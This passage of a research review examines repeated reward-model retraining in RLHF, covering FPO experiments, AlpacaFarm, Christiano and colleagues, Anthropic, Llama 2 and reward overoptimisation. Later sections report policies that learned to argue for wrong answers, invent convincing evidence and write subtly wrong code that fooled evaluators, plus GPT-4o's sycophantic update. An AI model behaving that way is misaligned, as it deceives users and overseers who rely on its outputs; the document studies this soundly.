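| Oracle-free FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
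| Oracle-aware against oracle-free FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The oracle-aware version needed the oracle's preference for all eight candidates, which came to 4,000 judgements over the whole run, while standard training needed only 500. With human labellers, a fairer comparison would give standard training the same number of labels.

Developers could use only the oracle-free version, and the evidence for it is weak. Its win rate is 52.5 per cent if each tie counts as half a win. Its p-value is 0.029 in a one-sided test and would be 0.057 in a two-sided test, and this reflects only the variation between prompts. Gauthier and colleagues trained each model once, so another random seed could reverse such a small difference.

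The oracle-free estimate of the reward model's error had the same sign as the oracle's version for 92.7 per cent of candidate responses, so its weaker result may come from inaccuracies in the size of the error rather than its direction. Applying the correction changed the selected response for 45 per cent of prompts, so a lack of changes does not explain the small gain.

These comparisons were all between trained models and did not include the original Llama model, so they cannot show whether standard training made the answers worse. They support FPO as a possible improvement but do not establish that alignment collapse happened in a language model.

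### Why the AlpacaFarm runs improved

In Wolf and colleagues' baseline, by contrast, the gap between proxy and gold scores shrank over four rounds, though the two studies used very different loops.

| Condition | Neural-network simulation | Llama experiment | AlpacaFarm baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable part of the reward model | Whole network | Final layer | Whole language model |
| Reward model's training data | Last 50 samples | Newest comparisons | All comparisons so far |
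| Reward model's start | Continues from the last update | Continues from the last update | Same base checkpoint every round |
| Policy's start | Continues from the last update | Continues from the last update | SFT policy every round |
| Policy training between reward model updates | 15 steps | Four selected responses | 6,000 PPO steps |

The AlpacaFarm baseline kept all its data, which also prevented collapse in the neural-network simulation. This can't be the whole explanation, because the AlpacaFarm runs that used only the latest data also avoided the first round's collapse. Each label in those runs compared two answers from the same policy. If one answer was more padded, the label could help the reward model separate padding from useful detail, whereas the linear reward model never had such a comparison.

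Restarting from the SFT policy probably helped as well. In the simulations, the policy carried every past mistake into the next iteration. The AlpacaFarm runs that continued from the previous policy are closer to the simulations. These runs did fail, but they had already overoptimised before any retraining, so their failure is weak evidence for alignment collapse.

A small reward model does not seem enough to cause collapse. The AlpacaFarm proxies were far smaller than the gold model, but the baseline still improved. The proxies were presumably flexible enough to learn from the new comparisons, whereas the linear model could not represent the true utility.

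Researchers could test for reinforcement directly by saving responses from every round and scoring them with each later reward model. Suppose the first reward model overrates padded answers from round one by two points. If later reward models overrate the same answers by three or four points, retraining is reinforcing the error. If later models stop overrating those answers but overrate newer responses, the policy is finding new errors faster than retraining removes them. Wolf and colleagues' gold model could supply the true scores for this test without new human labels.

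## Repeated rounds with human labellers

Commercial assistants learn from people's judgements, which cost more than those of a gold reward model and are sometimes wrong. Developers were retraining reward models on fresh human comparisons years before anyone simulated the process. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this for simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how Anthropic retrained a chat assistant roughly every week, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of a chat model at Meta.

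| Pipeline | Preference data | Reward function | Starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | All data | Mean of three current reward models | Continue from the last policy |
| Anthropic's assistant | All data | Latest reward model | Restart from the same initial model |
| *Llama 2* | All data | Best current models for helpfulness and safety | Restart from the base model, but imitate samples from earlier versions |

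All three studies kept the comparisons from earlier rounds, so they offer little evidence on whether doing so helps. Each also used one kind of starting policy throughout, so they can't show how much the choice of starting policy matters.

### Comparisons from the start of training only

In the 2017 experiments, people watched two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. Training ran continuously rather than in separate rounds. The policy trained against the current reward model while people labelled its recent clips, and the reward model kept training on all the comparisons collected so far.

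Christiano and colleagues asked for labels at a rate inversely proportional to the training time elapsed, so each doubling of training time got the same number of labels. For example, if people label 500 pairs between steps one million and two million, they label another 500 between two and four million. The reward model is then reasonably good early on but can still adapt later.

To test whether fresh comparisons mattered, the researchers collected all the labels at the beginning instead. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, producing endless rallies. With minor exceptions, every version used the same number of labels (700 per robotics task and 5,500 per Atari game), so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failure.

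This test is the control that the AlpacaFarm experiment lacked, but its result doesn't transfer directly to language models. The early clips came from a policy that had barely started learning, whereas an SFT policy already writes sensible answers, so a reward model trained only on SFT responses should miss less. The labels in this test also came from the true reward, not from people.

Continuing from the last policy worked here, perhaps because the reward model changed throughout training and the policy never spent long exploiting one version. In the Atari games, the researchers trained the reward model before the policy started learning, to reduce the chance that the policy would irreversibly learn bad behaviour from an untrained reward model.

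### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. They compared about 44,000 pairs from the initial model, 52,000 from best-of-n sampling (usually with n = 16) and 22,000 from policies trained with RLHF. The team updated the RLHF policies roughly every week for about five weeks. Each time, it added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model, then a new policy.

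The main reason for collecting new data was that the reward models became less reliable at high scores. A reward model is well calibrated if its predicted probability that people will prefer a response matches how often they do. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated overall, but their accuracy fell when both responses in a pair scored highly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and two good responses tend to have similar scores. Another round of labelling directly addresses only the shortage of good responses in the training data.

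The final reward model's accuracy fits this explanation. It correctly predicted 74 per cent of held-out choices for the initial model's responses, 70 per cent for best-of-n responses and 67 per cent for responses from the RLHF policies. It had trained on all three kinds of response, so the decline probably reflects harder comparisons as well as unfamiliar responses. If so, gains from later rounds would shrink even if the reward model's training data always matched the policy's current responses.

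Some overoptimisation also remained. The policies improved during training, but crowdworkers' preferences between checkpoints did not match the gains that the reward model predicted.

The team also tested for overoptimisation without collecting new labels. It split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of them. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other. This test misses errors that both models share, such as those caused by bias in the crowdworkers' labels.

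To test whether fresher data helped, the team compared two policies trained with identical settings. One used 44,000 comparisons from the initial model. The other also used 44,000, with about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, which is good evidence that fresher data can help even when the dataset doesn't grow.

However, a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling, so the experiment does not isolate the value of data from RLHF policies. Best-of-16 sampling moves only about 1.8 nats from the initial model and requires no reinforcement learning. A third policy trained on equal parts of initial and best-of-n data would have shown whether the weekly rounds added anything. The team thought that crowdworkers' labelling probably improved during the project, so better labels on the fresher comparisons may also have contributed.

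Anthropic collected no new harmlessness data in the weekly rounds. For the older data, crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful responses and had chosen the more harmful of each pair, so the comparisons contained few examples of an excellent reply to a harmful request. Extra rounds of helpfulness comparisons would not have supplied such examples. Some early policies learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which Anthropic partly fixed by using more helpfulness prompts during policy training.

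### Five versions of Llama 2-Chat

Meta collected over 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two model variants and recorded how much better their choice was. According to *Llama 2*, a reward model can quickly lose accuracy if it isn't trained on the latest policy's responses, so Meta gathered new comparisons before training each version.

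This kind of decline is hard to measure because accuracy also depends on how different the two responses are. Meta's helpfulness reward model chose correctly in 80.7 per cent of pairs where annotators thought one response was significantly better, but in only 54.7 per cent where they thought the difference was negligible. If a newer policy writes more uniform answers, accuracy will fall even if the reward model is as good as before at judging pairs with the same level of difference. Comparing old and new reward models on the newest batch, separately for each level of difference, would distinguish the two causes.

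Until the fourth version, Meta fine-tuned on answers selected by best-of-n sampling from the latest policy, without using PPO. The third version was trained only on samples from the second, and was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. Meta says this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

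The samples that Meta had left out were examples for the policy to imitate, and the reward model had kept its old preference data throughout. The lost ability therefore shows a risk of training a policy only on its predecessor's outputs. It is not evidence for training reward models on all the data, because dropping old comparisons could affect a reward model quite differently.

Meta checked each new version of the policy against the previous one by including both in the next week's comparisons. This required no extra labels and could reveal that the policy had got worse. Meta also scored the policies with a second reward model, trained on various public preference datasets, and saw no sign that the two models' scores were diverging. *Llama 2* suggests that the repeated updates may have prevented overoptimisation, but there was no comparable run without updates to test this.

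The final model did less well in human evaluation than in automatic evaluation. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version beat ChatGPT more than 60 per cent of the time. Human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter version to ChatGPT in 36 per cent of comparisons and called 31.5 per cent ties, so it won about 53 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. The two evaluations used different prompts, so the difference in judges may explain only part of the gap.

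### What retraining cannot correct

In the simulations, the gold reward model's scores counted as the truth, so a proxy that matched them perfectly would have had no errors left. When people supply the labels, the error has two parts:

proxy score − true quality = (proxy score − labellers' valuation) + (labellers' valuation − true quality).

Retraining on the policy's latest responses can reduce the first part. It can't reduce the second, because the new labels contain the same mistake.

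The padded answer to the furniture question had a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 3.1. Suppose labellers mistake its length for thoroughness and value it at 2.5. Perfect retraining would lower its score to 2.5, which is still higher than the short answer's value of 2. The policy would keep padding, and labellers would prefer the padded answers in new comparisons.

Random mistakes are less serious, since more labels can average them out. In the Atari games, human comparisons often worked about as well as 40 per cent fewer perfect ones. Christiano and colleagues also limited the damage from careless labels by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choice, their reward model used

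0.9p + 0.05.

This never falls below 0.05, so the loss on a single label never exceeds 3.0. Without the adjustment, a label that contradicted a 10-point lead would have a loss of about 10.

Language tasks can have much noisier labels. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63 per cent of a sample of comparisons. If the researchers were always right and the crowdworkers' mistakes were random, detecting a small difference in quality would take about 15 times as many comparisons as with perfect labels, which is expensive but possible.

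But some of the crowdworkers' mistakes followed a pattern. Anthropic did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Collecting 15 times as many of these labels would only train the reward model to favour such links more consistently.

### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether policies learn to exploit labellers' mistakes. They used tasks with known correct answers so they could measure human approval and correctness separately.

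In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter policy wrote programs. Its reward depended on whether each program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

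The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. They sampled 250 questions for each task. Evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program and received bonuses for correct judgements. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
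|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The policies hardly became more accurate, but people approved of their outputs more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase there can't come from a change in which questions it answered correctly.

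The trained policies argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs were harder to read but contained fewer obvious mistakes. Some incorrect programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote, although the policy had never seen those tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort does not explain their mistakes.

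Wen and colleagues also trained policies with true correctness as the reward. These policies became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

A new round of labels from the same evaluators could make the problem worse. Suppose a retrained reward model predicts their approval perfectly and uses the log-odds of approval as its score. At the approval rates for the general reward model, a wrong answer would score log(0.467/0.533), or −0.13, in the old style and log(0.702/0.298), or 0.86, in the new style, a gain of about one point with no improvement in correctness.

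That calculation goes beyond the experiment, which covered only one round and did not retrain the reward models. People who compare two responses side by side might also notice errors they would miss when reading one alone. A direct test would run several rounds with labels from hurried evaluators and check each round's responses against known correct answers. If approval kept rising but accuracy did not, the policy would be overoptimising for the labellers' approval.

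Better labels are expensive, but a developer could pay for fewer, more careful judgements. The correct answers for the reading task, for example, came from three to five people working without a time limit. Automatic detection looks less promising, because one method that identified bad code from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment.

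### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a preliminary explanation. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the user ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

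A small change in weighting can reverse which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the main signal but three points higher on user ratings. If user ratings make up 10 per cent of the reward, the frank answer leads by 0.6 points, but if they make up 30 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction. The new reward had come from much the same kind of judgement. If users like flattery when they rate answers, they will probably also like it when they try a new model.

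This case shows that adding recent human feedback can make the overall reward worse. It was not a controlled test of user feedback, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It also does not establish overoptimisation in the strict sense, which would require showing that quality fell as training continued.

### Current practice

Developers differ in how much they disclose about updating their reward models. Nie and colleagues explain that Meta's preference dataset grows with each deployment. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each involving new post-training and rewards from a variety of sources. In that account, OpenAI does not say how often it retrains the reward models or whether it keeps old preference data.

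Smaller developers may be unable to pay for new human labels in every round. For this case, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, train a preference model on public datasets and use it to label each round's new responses. These labels reflect only what the preference model learned before the first round. This is close to the gold-model method, except that the labelling model's judgements are no longer correct by definition. Further rounds can therefore fit the policy more closely to the preference model's mistakes.

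For some tasks, a developer can do without a reward model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose reinforcement learning used only prompts with answers that a program could check, partly to avoid a learned reward whose noise could dominate training. This approach leaves no reward model to retrain, but the check can still be incomplete. Wen and colleagues also used an automatic check to reward programs. When it ran only two simple tests per problem, training made the programs more convincing but hardly more likely to be correct. Accuracy improved when the policy had to pass every available test.
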